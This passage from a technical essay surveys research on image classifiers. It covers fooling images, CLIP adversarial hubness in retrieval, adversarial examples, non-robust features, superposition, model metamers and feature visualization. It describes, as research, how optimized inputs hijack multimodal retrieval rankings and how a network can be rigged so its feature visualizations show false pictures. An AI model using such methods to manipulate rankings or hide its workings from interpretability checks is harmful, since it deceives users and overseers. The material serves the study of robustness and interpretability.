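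Unlike softmax probabilities, these similarities don't have to add up to one, so an image can score highly with many captions at once. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image $x$ that scores well with a whole set of captions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ by maximizing the worst of its scores:

$$\max_x \; \min_k \; s(x, c_k)$$

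Gradient ascent from a random start found an unrecognisable image that scored about 0.54 with each of the titles of ten famous paintings, whereas the *Mona Lisa* scores 0.32 with its own title. Another such image, aimed at 25 ImageNet classes, outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs of those classes. It also outscored 87.3% of the photographs in the 975 untargeted classes, and in further tests with dogs, vegetables, vehicles and instruments, the effect spread to related words. An evolutionary version of the method, which needed no access to the model's weights, produced an image that outscored 97.92% of the photographs in its target classes.

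Freiberger and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the modality gap, a known property of these models. Images and captions occupy separate regions of the shared space, so a photograph always makes a wide angle with its caption, about 73 degrees for a score of 0.3. An input that lies nearer to the captions than any natural photograph does can be closer to all of them at once. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the two regions towards each other. The share of photographs that the old image outscored fell from 99.92% to 3.2%, which supports the explanation, but a new search against the shifted model raised the share to 63.2%. The gap therefore seems to be a large part of the cause, but not all of it. BLIP and SigLIP, two later models trained on similar principles, were also vulnerable.

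These images distort ranking more than classification. If CLIP were used to choose which of the ten titles best fits the image, the titles' scores would be nearly equal. But when an image search engine ranks images by how well they fit a given title, the fooling image comes first every time. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024) measured this on a large photo collection with another model, ImageBind. One optimized item ranked first for 21,136 queries, while the most frequently retrieved natural item ranked first for 102. In the most resistant combination of model and dataset, the ratio was only 1.9.

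### Multimodal models as breeders

The closest experiment with the large multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 is a reconstruction of Picbreeder. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with such models, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model looked at 15 CPPN images at a time, chose parents for 20 generations, and published one result to a shared archive.

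Some of the published images were recognisable, including a car and a set of soda cans seen from above. But when the researchers gave the model many different personalities, 10–20% of the archive consisted of busy patterns that nobody could interpret. They compare these patterns to the images of Nguyen and colleagues. With smaller models, the images drifted much further towards noise.

This is weak evidence that larger models have narrower categories. The models chose from a handful of random variations, and no search maximized the score of a named class. Earle and colleagues also did not measure confidence. No published study appears to have run the 2014 search against a current multimodal model and reported the model's confidence.

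### Part of the object, or none of it

These images could mean that a learned category is what *Ironing Out the Squiggles* calls a "squiggly alien set", with little relation to the object. Nguyen and colleagues prefer the interpretation that the category depends on real features, such as a baseball's red stitching, but doesn't require the rest of the object.

Evidence from ordinary photographs supports the second reading. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) masked the pixels of a photograph step by step, starting with those that mattered least to the score, to find a small set still sufficient for the label. For Inception v3, an ImageNet network, about 9% of the pixels were enough for 90% confidence on average. These pixels often lay outside the object. For a pizza they traced the plate and the table, and for a panda they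 included bamboo.

On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, 5% of the pixels were enough. Four people who saw only those pixels named the right class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Yet new networks trained only on such subsets of pixels classified subsets from unseen photographs about as well as ordinary networks classify whole photographs. Carter and colleagues conclude that the subsets contain real statistical signals that people don't notice. However, the choice of pixels may itself reveal the label, because a trained network selected them for their support of its predicted class. Randomly chosen pixels still carried enough signal for about 50% accuracy.

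Partial features explain the CPPN images well. They are a less natural explanation for static, or for a mostly black canvas with scattered coloured dots, where nobody has found anything like stitching. If such images contained real features of the object, other networks trained on the same photographs should respond to them. Borji (2026) ran a similar test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, but started with real images and altered them until they looked like coloured noise while one network still gave them their original labels. A second network of a different design gave the same label to 97% of the altered digits, 36% of the CIFAR-10 photographs and 10% of the ImageNet photographs. This suggests that, on complex images, most of what the first network was responding to was specific to that network.

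Learned categories probably contain both patterned images and images made of dots, and the encoding strongly affects which kind a search finds. A CPPN draws stripes, grids and symmetrical shapes, so if a grid of buttons is enough for the classifier to label an image "remote control", a search using a CPPN will find the grid. A search that changes one pixel at a time is much more likely to produce dots.

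## Small changes a network notices and large ones it ignores

When a search starts from noise, nobody can say beforehand what the finished image should be called. Starting from a photograph of a paperclip avoids this problem because people already agree on what the photograph shows. Researchers have used real images to measure two opposite mismatches between networks and people. They can look for the smallest change that alters the network's answer while people still see the same object. They can also replace nearly everything in the image while holding the network's internal response fixed, and then ask people what they see.

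### The smallest change that alters the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, introduced the term "adversarial example". They took a correctly classified image $x$, chose a wrong label $l$, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that makes the classifier $f$ answer $l$:

$$\min_r \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

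The second condition keeps all $m$ pixel values valid. This problem is too hard to solve exactly, so they minimized $c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x + r, l)$ instead. The loss is small when the network assigns a high probability to $l$, and a larger constant $c$ penalizes changes to the image more heavily. They tried different values of $c$ to find a small change that still produced the wrong label.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports finding a small change that caused a misclassification for every image tried, in every network studied. The changes that made AlexNet classify a random selection of photographs as ostriches averaged 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness. On handwritten digits, a chosen distortion of about 0.06 reduced the accuracy of small networks to zero. Random noise about 16 times as large made the digits hard for people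 to read, but 51% of them were still classified correctly.

When a network calls an altered photograph of a paperclip an ostrich, its paperclip category leaves out an image that people would include, and its ostrich category includes one that they would leave out. Adversarial perturbations are therefore evidence of a category's breadth, as well as of the narrowness or fragility they are usually taken to show. If nearly any photograph can be altered so that the network classifies it as an ostrich, then the network's ostrich category comes within two brightness steps of nearly every photograph. This fits the finding by Fort and colleagues that the region for each class has almost as many dimensions as image space.

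Many of the altered digits also fooled networks with a different structure and networks trained on a separate half of the data, which suggests that the errors aren't just accidents of a single training run. Digits altered to fool a network with two layers of 200 units produced a 20.3% error rate in a network with two layers of 100, while larger random noise produced no errors. Digits altered to fool the smaller network produced an error rate of only 6.6% in the larger one, so the effect is real but uneven. The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues explains how many tiny changes can add up to a large one. It doesn't explain what, if anything, the changes that lead a network to answer "ostrich" have in common with ostriches.

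### Training a network on wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that they have quite a lot in common. They define a feature very broadly, as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

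It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change $\delta$ to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x + \delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but a small change to the image can reverse it. Suppose that paperclips in the office supply firm's photographs tend to have a regularity in the brightness of neighbouring pixels that is far too faint for anyone to see. This regularity would help predict the label, but a change of one or two brightness steps could reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favour the bend in the wire over the faint regularity.

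To find out whether such patterns exist in real datasets, Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network and chose a new class for each of its training photographs, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. They perturbed the cat photograph until the network classified it as a dog, keeping the size of the change within a limit that amounts to about two brightness steps per value on CIFAR-10. Then they stored the result with the label "dog". To a person, the new collection looks like the old one with the labels mixed up. They trained a new network from scratch on only this collection and tested it on unmodified photographs with the correct labels.

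"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes two versions of its relabeled training set. One assigns each image a new class at random, and the other always moves a given class to the same wrong class, so that, for example, every cat becomes a "dog". The paper reports results for both versions on CIFAR-10 and on a form of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on restricted ImageNet |
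|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, fixed new class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The surprising result is in the last row, where the new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs right. The visible content of its training images teaches a network to call cats dogs, so a network that learned only from that content would get almost every test photograph wrong. Guessing would get 10% right. Only the perturbations could have taught the network the right answers, so a perturbation towards "dog" must contain something that real photographs of dogs also contain.

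The random version is weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests, because a perturbation towards "dog" may add a faint trace that people could recognise as doglike. Goh (2019) estimated in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such traces can explain at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy in the random version. They are much less likely to explain the result in the fixed version, where the visible content of every image points to the wrong answer.

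The same patterns could explain why perturbations made for one network also fool others. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed version. Those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the original network's perturbations, as one would expect if both effects depend on the same patterns in the data.

On this account, a learned category is broad in a fairly ordinary way, because it includes images that have only part of what the network uses to recognise the class. The fooling image of a baseball had only the red stitching. An image of a cat altered to be classified as a dog also has some of the features the network uses to recognise dogs, but people can't see them.

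### Perturbations with nothing to teach

Not every perturbation contains such a pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations designed to exclude it. He trained one target network $f$ and ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, which differed from it only in their random starting weights. For an image $x$ with true class $y$ and a target class $t$, he then minimized

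$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y)$$

where $L$ is the classification loss. The first term moves the image towards the wrong class in the eyes of the target network. The second keeps it in the right class for the other ten, so it should remove anything that networks in general read as a sign of $t$.

When each pixel value could change by at most 8 brightness steps, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, about as often as ordinary ones. But they made a newly trained network predict the target class only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving each image the label of the next class on the list. A network trained on ordinary perturbations classified 23.7% of real test photographs correctly, while one trained on his perturbations classified only 2.5% correctly. The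 second network had learned to match the visible content to the shifted labels, which it predicted for 75.9% of the test photographs.

He also showed that a network can be fragile when the data contain no subtle patterns. In a toy task, each image was all black or all white with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A simple classifier can solve this task and tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorized nearly all the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had memorized the wrong labels.

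Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful patterns, and that fixing the other kind would not solve the problem. That seems right, and the two results are compatible. They also argued that networks trained on their fixed version learn the hidden patterns more than the visible content, but this appears to depend on the set-up. In Nakkiran's repetition with ordinary perturbations, the network agreed more with the visible content than with the hidden patterns when he limited the change to each pixel (40.4% against 23.7%), and slightly less when he limited the total size of the change (27.3% against 33.2%).

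A network includes some images in a category that people would leave out. Some of these images contain real signs of the class that people can't see, while in others no second network detects any sign of it. The usual methods for finding perturbations mostly make whatever changes lower the loss fastest, and they produce a mixture of both.

### Features that share directions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Suppose each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 500 outputs has room for only 500 directions at right angles to each other, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works because any one image contains only a few features, so they rarely interfere with each other.

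If an image contains features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $v_i$ of length one, and the network reads off feature $j$ by projecting onto $v_j$, it gets

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

Interference from many unrelated features can add up to a false reading. Suppose "paperclip" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. A photograph that contains five of them at full strength adds 0.25 to the paperclip reading, which the network can learn to ignore. An adversary who raises all 200 by just 0.1 adds 1.0, as much as a real paperclip would. No natural photograph contains a little of 200 unrelated things, so training hardly ever penalizes the network for this error.

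Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, noticed that their small models became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as they stored more features per dimension, but hesitated to say how much this explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, made the stronger claim that superposition may be the main cause. They trained 30 toy models to compress 100 features into 20 units, and varied how often each feature occurred. Rarer features led to more superposition and, apart from one dip, to more vulnerability. In the reverse direction, adversarial training reduced superposition.

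Gorton and Lewis's evidence from a real image network, ResNet18, is less direct because nobody knows its true features, so they can't be counted. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that try to rebuild a layer's activity from a few active features at a time. The autoencoders worked better on adversarially trained versions of ResNet18, which would make sense if those versions have less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not think of another explanation, but adversarial training changes much about a network, so I would be surprised if superposition were the only difference that affected the result.

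A second measurement gives more direct evidence about the mechanism. In the last stage of the network, perturbed images activated 351 of the autoencoder's features, compared with 126 for clean images, as would be expected if an attack works by raising many features at once.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out what the best attack should look like. In a simple linear network, the most efficient way to move an image from class $s$ to class $t$ is to change each input feature $i$ in proportion to

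$$v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$$

where $w_t$ and $w_s$ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. An unrelated feature gets a push if its direction happens to overlap with the difference. The attacks that gradient search found in their toy networks matched this prediction closely, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave a network as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at all.

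The toy networks also suggest why attacks carry over from one network to another. When features occurred independently in the training data, each network arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks worked on a second network. When the data contained strong correlations between features, all the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% of attacks worked on a second network.

On real photographs, the account holds up best in networks with an artificial bottleneck. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and forced them to represent the ten classes in two dimensions. An attack that changed the prediction from truck to car also suppressed "horse" and raised "ship", and the predicted side effects correlated with the actual ones at 0.89. But those networks were 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16,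 though attacks still succeeded. Overlap between classes in the last layer therefore explains rather little about those attacks. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis suggest, but did not test, that superposition can also explain the relabelling result. In their account, a perturbation would be an odd combination of many useful features, from which a new network could still learn. If this is correct, the network's paperclip category contains both paperclips and a vast number of faint mixtures of other things. This might also help explain the high-scoring static described in the previous section.

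### Real properties or artefacts

A pattern can predict "dog" on new photographs without being a property of dogs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that the relabelling experiment rules out overfitting, since the patterns help the network classify natural images it has never seen. He asks whether such a pattern is an artefact or a property that dogs really have but people happen not to perceive.

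Artefacts can be useful for prediction. A lens flare reliably indicates a bright light in front of the camera, even though the lens produces the flare and it is not part of the scene. The faint regularity in the firm's paperclip photographs could come from the metal or from the lamp over the firm's photography table. We cannot determine which from test accuracy, because the test photographs were taken at the same table. Photographs taken elsewhere would be more informative, but the relabelling experiment's test images came from the same collections as its training images.

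People may also detect more of these patterns than their own labels suggest. Buckner describes experiments in which people saw adversarial images and chose which label they thought a computer would give. They picked the computer's label well above chance for most images. Choosing between offered labels is much easier than naming an image unprompted, so the result doesn't show that people would accept the label themselves.

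### Images a network cannot tell from a photograph

The opposite mismatch is excessive invariance, in which the network's response stays the same even though the object is gone. Vision scientists have long used a related idea, metamers, which are pairs of lights that look exactly alike despite having different mixtures of wavelengths. Each of the eye's three types of colour sensor responds the same way to both lights, so metamers show which differences between mixtures the eye discards.

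Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks. They showed a network a photograph $x$ and recorded the whole list of numbers $f_l(x)$ at some stage $l$. Then they started from white noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent to minimize

$$\frac{\lVert f_l(x') - f_l(x) \rVert}{\lVert f_l(x) \rVert}$$

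Each stage of these networks receives only the previous stage's output, so once the new image $x'$ matches the photograph at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, including the final scores. Feather and colleagues kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph far more closely than random pairs of natural images match each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the photograph.

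Such images are unsurprising. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the general count. If an input has $d$ numbers and the network's response varies in $r$ independent ways around it, then tiny changes in $d - r$ independent directions leave the response the same. For an image of 150,528 values and a late layer of 2,048 features, this gives at least 148,480 directions. The important question is whether the network ignores the same changes as people do.

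Feather and colleagues tested this on about twenty people in each experiment, who sorted images into 16 everyday categories. They used five standard image networks and later five more trained on larger datasets. People recognised metamers from early stages quite well, but their accuracy fell from stage to stage, nearly to chance (about 6%) at the latest ones. Many of the late metamers looked like noise, yet the networks classified them as accurately as the original photographs. The same happened with networks trained without labels and with two speech networks, whose late metamers people could not identify as words. Running the optimization in other ways did little to help people recognise the metamers.

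Of these tests, metamers bear most directly on breadth. A fooling image only has to produce one high score, and the rest of the network's response may differ from its response to a real paperclip. A late metamer reproduces the network's entire response to the photograph at that stage, so all later stages respond identically to both images. Feature-space checks like that of Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also fail to distinguish them if they use that stage or a later one.

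A metamer of a dog photograph can look like a truck to people, even though its late features are nearly the same as the dog photograph's. Ilyas and colleagues used much the same procedure for another purpose, starting from an unrelated photograph instead of from noise. With an ordinary network, each finished image looked more like its starting photograph than like the one whose features it matched. New networks trained on these images still did well on real test photographs, so the matched features did contain information about the matched photograph's class that people could not see.

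The metamer test doesn't show how much of a category consists of such images, because a search from white noise finds only the matches it can reach. A network could also pass the test and still lack some human invariances, as Feather and colleagues note.

### Metamers for several networks at once

When people could not recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually could not either. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances beyond those the task requires. Ordinary adversarial perturbations, by contrast, often transfer to other networks. A plausible reason for the difference is that a perturbation can use patterns in the data that many networks have learned, while a metamer made from noise keeps random values wherever its own network isn't sensitive to them, and another network may be.

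If the surplus differs from network to network, then an image matched to several networks at once should look more like the original. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, using groups of three or four networks. They matched the image to one network for ten steps, moved on to the next, and repeated the cycle thousands of times. At about 80% of each network's depth, metamers from single networks were unrecognisable. Metamers from a group of four ordinary convolutional networks, the family that includes AlexNet and ResNet, were recognisable, but those from a group of four ordinary vision transformers were not.

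This suggests that much of the surplus in convolutional networks belongs to individual networks, and that transformers share more of theirs. But Lukas and colleagues scored recognisability with other networks and automatic measures of image quality, not with human participants, which leaves an important gap in the evidence. Feather and colleagues found that networks predict human recognition well, but they found this for metamers of single networks. An image optimized for four networks might also be recognisable to a fifth for reasons unrelated to what people see.

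Adversarial training also makes metamers more recognisable. Xu and colleagues describe it as the most effective of the changes that Feather and colleagues tried, and Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2025) therefore chose an adversarially trained network to guide their measurements of human metamers in *MAME*. Even so, late metamers remained much harder to recognise than natural images in every network that Feather and colleagues tested. A network's resistance to small perturbations also poorly predicted how recognisable its metamers were.

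### Why resisting small changes can make a network ignore large ones

Jacobsen and colleagues argued in 2018 that excessive invariance is a weakness in its own right, and that attention to tiny perturbations had obscured it. They used networks that discard no information, so one can run them backwards from the output to the image. The output consists of the class logits and a remainder. They combined the logits of one image with the remainder of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second but had exactly the logits of the first. The network kept all the information about the visible object but did not use it to compute the logits. They blamed the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to separate the classes but not for using the rest.

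Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2020 that training a classifier to ignore small changes to an image can also make it ignore changes that matter to people. Suppose a classifier gives the same answer to every image within a distance $\epsilon$ of a photograph. If people would put one of those images in a different class from the photograph, the classifier must be wrong about at least one of them. The larger $\epsilon$ is, the more such images there are.

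Distance in pixels is a poor measure of meaning, so a network that ignores small changes may also ignore some that change what the image shows. Changing every pixel of a 28 by 28 handwritten digit by 0.2 leaves the digit easy to read, and the total size of the change, $\lVert \delta \rVert_2$, is 5.6. A change of the same size could instead turn 31 pixels from black to white, which may be enough to close the top of a 4 and make it a 9. A network that ignores every change of that size will still classify it as a 4. Tramèr and colleagues made changes of this kind to digits, keeping them within the range that adversarially trained networks, and even networks with a mathematical guarantee, were supposed to ignore. Human labellers assigned the altered digits to a new class, while the networks still assigned them to the old one.

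The conflict disappears when $\epsilon$ is small enough. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change that made the network label images as ostriches has the same total size as completely changing about six of the 150,528 values, or two pixels. Changing two pixels can't turn a picture of a paperclip into one of a staple. A classifier could in principle ignore all changes of that size without ignoring any that matter to people. For larger changes, it would need a measure of distance that matches human judgment more closely than differences in pixel values do.

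## What feature visualizations show and what they add

Researchers also optimize images to understand a network rather than to fool it. Suppose one unit in the office supply firm's network responds strongly to several hundred catalogue photographs, all of paperclips on a wooden desk. The unit may be responding to the bent wire or to the wood grain, and the photographs don't show which because the two always occur together. Feature visualization, also known as activation maximization, constructs an image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. If wood grain doesn't increase the unit's activation, the optimization won't favor including it.

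In symbols, the method looks for

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \big[\, a(x) - \lambda R(x) \,\big]$$

where $a(x)$ is the unit's activation for the image $x$, $R(x)$ is a penalty for looking unnatural, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. The search usually starts from random noise and raises the bracketed quantity by gradient ascent on the pixels. The target can be a single unit, a class logit, a combination of units, or a channel, which is one unit applied at every position in the image.

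Erhan and colleagues introduced the method in 2009, and Simonyan and colleagues used it to generate class images in 2013. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) collected the techniques that make it work and published pictures for every channel of GoogLeNet. They also argued that optimization separates what causes a unit to activate from what merely appears alongside it in photographs, as the example of the paperclips on the desk illustrates.

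### What keeps the noise out

Without a penalty, the method mostly fails because the optimizer produces noise and fine repetitive patterns that the unit responds to very strongly. Olah and colleagues found that a long enough run brings out some of what the unit detects in photographs, but the fine patterns still dominate. They think these patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, but don't fully understand them. The patterns seem to arise partly because many layers apply their filters only at every second position or so, which leaves a grid-like pattern in the gradient.

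Useful pictures therefore require an image prior, which is any rule or model that keeps an optimized image close to natural ones. The simplest priors discourage differences between neighbouring pixels, either by blurring the image between steps or with a penalty called total variation, for example

$$R(x) = \sum_{i,j} (x_{i+1,j} - x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i,j+1} - x_{i,j})^2$$

On a grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, a faint checkerboard whose neighbouring pixels differ by only 0.1 adds about 999 to the penalty, because the image has almost 100,000 pairs of neighbours. A sharp edge from black to white down the full height of the image adds only 224. The penalty therefore discourages fine noise much more than outlines. It also discourages thin lines and textures, which is a problem if the unit responds to wire.

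With random shifts, the optimizer instead has to find an image that activates the unit even when the image is moved, rescaled or rotated slightly. Before each step, Olah and colleagues moved the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and moved it again by up to 8 pixels. A pattern of alternating light and dark pixels reverses when the image moves by one pixel, so what raises the activation in one version may lower it in the next. The outline of a large paperclip barely changes after the same move.

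Frequency weighting changes the optimizer's steps but not its objective. Any image is a sum of waves, from slow changes across the whole picture to alternations between neighbouring pixels, and in natural images the high-frequency waves are much weaker. Suppose the optimizer adjusts a number $c_f$ for each frequency $f$, and the wave's strength in the image is $c_f / f$. A gradient step then changes the wave in proportion to $1/f^2$, because the division by $f$ applies once in the gradient and again when the image is rebuilt. If the unit's activation is equally sensitive to both waves, a wave with 50 cycles across the picture changes 1/2,500 as much as a wave with one cycle. Every image is still possible in principle. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the weighting only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends.

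The strongest priors are learned. Restricting the optimizer to the outputs of an image generator trained on photographs produces the most realistic results, but makes it unclear which parts of a picture reflect the unit and which come from the generator. Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a scale from optimization with no prior, which yields adversarial patterns, to searching the dataset for photographs that activate the unit.

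Even with a good prior, one optimized picture can make a unit look narrower than it is. Olah and colleagues describe a unit whose picture seemed to show the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward curves. They then optimized several pictures at once, using an objective that favoured differences between them. Some of these had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Dataset photographs that activated the unit broadly confirmed this, and one showed a spoon with a fur-like texture and colour. Another unit responded to two kinds of animal face and to car bodies.

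### Scenes and noise from one kind of score

The clearest demonstration of how much depends on the prior uses CLIP, whose score measures how well an image fits a caption. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, looked for images that score highly with descriptions such as "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland". When they optimized the pixels directly, they got noise. So they wrote the image as a sum of pictures at many resolutions, from a single pixel that colours the whole image up to the full 224 by 224:

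$$I = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\tanh\Big(\sum_{r} \text{resize}_{224}(P_r)\Big)$$

Here $P_r$ is an $r$ by $r$ pixel picture. The resize function stretches it to full size, and the tanh function keeps the result within the valid range of pixel values. The optimizer adjusts all the pictures at the same time.

Part of the effect probably comes from how gradients add up. A single value in the 7 by 7 picture controls a patch of roughly 32 by 32 pixels, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients of about a thousand pixels. These accumulate if brightening the whole patch would raise the score, but cancel if a fine alternating pattern would raise it. Broad shapes therefore develop quickly and noise slowly, much as with frequency weighting. Fort and Whitaker say they lack a complete theory of why the method avoids adversarial solutions so well.

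Each run took 100 steps and finished in seconds on one graphics processor. Each step made 32 copies of the image, shifted each copy at random by up to 56 pixels, added noise, and averaged the gradients over the copies and over three CLIP models. Although none of the models had been trained to make images, the results included an erupting volcano with a plume, Cambridge on a winter night, and national flags that were recognisable but far from perfect.

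Fort and Whitaker also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Without multiple resolutions, using shifts, noise and several models gave an image with some structure but no coherent scene. Multiple resolutions alone were not sufficient either. Three models worked only slightly better than one, but some CLIP models were "particularly bad at being turned into generators without any obvious reason ...". Quality also varied between runs and between prompts.

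Without a further correction, the search tends to produce images containing the text of the description, since a picture of the words "volcanic eruption" matches that description well. Fort and Whitaker prevented this by subtracting 0.3 or 0.6 times the image's score for the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". In many runs they also subtracted part of the score for "multiple exposure", to avoid overlaid images, and added phrases about lighting and rendering to improve the look.

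### One category with both kinds of image

Both searches scored images by CLIP's similarity to a caption, so the images that score highly for "volcanic eruption" include noise as well as pictures a person would call an eruption. Fort and Whitaker draw the same conclusion. Writing the image as a sum of pictures at different resolutions does not exclude the noise, because the finest picture can produce almost any image by itself. With this form, the optimizer reaches a scene because it takes different steps through the same space of images.

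Much of the scene must come from CLIP, because a sum of blurred and sharp pictures doesn't specify that a plume rises from a mountain or how a street in Cambridge looks at night. This is evidence against reading too much into the fooling images of 2014, from which Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks learn small and medium-sized features and little global structure. At least some networks contain a fair amount of information about how the parts of a scene fit together, even though an image can score highly without those parts. The need to discourage stacked images suggests that repetition raises CLIP's scores too.

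The inference is limited partly because the two searches did not maximize exactly the same quantity. Random shifts, added noise and the subtracted phrases all change the score. A noise image that scores highly in one exact position might score poorly on average over 32 shifted copies, so a category defined by the averaged score might contain less noise. The version without multiple resolutions partly addresses this concern, because it used the shifts and still produced no coherent scene. The evidence also consists of example pictures judged by eye, which don't show how often the method fails.

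The experiment also doesn't settle which kind of image would score highest in an unrestricted search. CLIP gives the noise image made by Freiberger and colleagues a far higher score for painting titles than it gives the *Mona Lisa* for its own title. This is evidence that noise would score highest, although optimized scenes may also outscore real photographs. Because the category contains both kinds of image, we can't conclude that it is narrow when a search with a strong prior produces a recognisable picture, or that the network has learned nothing about volcanoes when a search without such a prior produces noise.

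### Whether the pictures help people predict a network

If a visualization reveals what a unit responds to, someone who has seen it should be able to guess which photographs activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this with channels of GoogLeNet in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). They showed people reference images for a channel and then two new photographs, one that activated the channel strongly and one that didn't, and asked which was which. When the reference images were feature visualizations, people chose correctly 82% of the time. When they were strongly activating photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, people chose correctly 92% of the time, and their correct answers were nearly four seconds faster on average. With only one reference image, accuracy was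 65% for a visualization and 73% for a photograph.

Experts did no better than lay people, and choosing channels with clear pictures did not raise the scores significantly. The result is rather damaging for the method's everyday use. But people only had to judge photographs, which gave photographs a natural advantage as references. The experiment also did not test whether optimized images help people predict a unit's response to unnatural inputs, which matter most for the breadth of a category.

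In a follow-up, *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. People had to say which copy activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, about 67% with optimized ones, and 66% to 67% with photographs and other kinds of reference. Optimization may well separate the wire from the wood grain in principle, but optimized images helped people in this experiment no more than ordinary photographs did.

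### How to fake a visualization

A visualization can also be completely wrong about how a unit treats photographs. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks to prove it. They took a unit $F$ that responds to feathers and a unit $D$ that responds to doughnuts, and added a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for images from a visualization run. Then they wired up a new unit $A$:

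$$B = \max(0,\; D - kE), \qquad C = \max\big(0,\; F - k(1 - E)\big), \qquad A = B + C$$

The constant $k$ is very large. For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so $B$ is zero and $A$ equals the feather unit. During visualization, $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals the doughnut unit. Visualizing $A$ therefore produces a doughnut, even though $A$ responds to feathers in photographs. The classifier can easily distinguish photographs from optimized images, which look artificial from the first step to the last, and it was right 99.49% of the time.

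Geirhos and colleagues repeated the circuit for every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet, so that visualizing each unit produced the picture belonging to a different unit. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In another version, the visualizations showed the *Mona Lisa*.

Geirhos and colleagues also found a way to do this without a classifier. Optimized images usually drive a unit far beyond its activation on any photograph, so the researchers added a component that stays at zero until the activation passes the highest level they had seen on photographs. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly the same visualization, and the network's accuracy did not change. This manipulation requires access to the network, and the researchers don't suggest that it is common. Even in an unmodified network, though, the peak that a visualization finds lies well outside the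 range of activations covered in training or testing.

### Different routes to the same output

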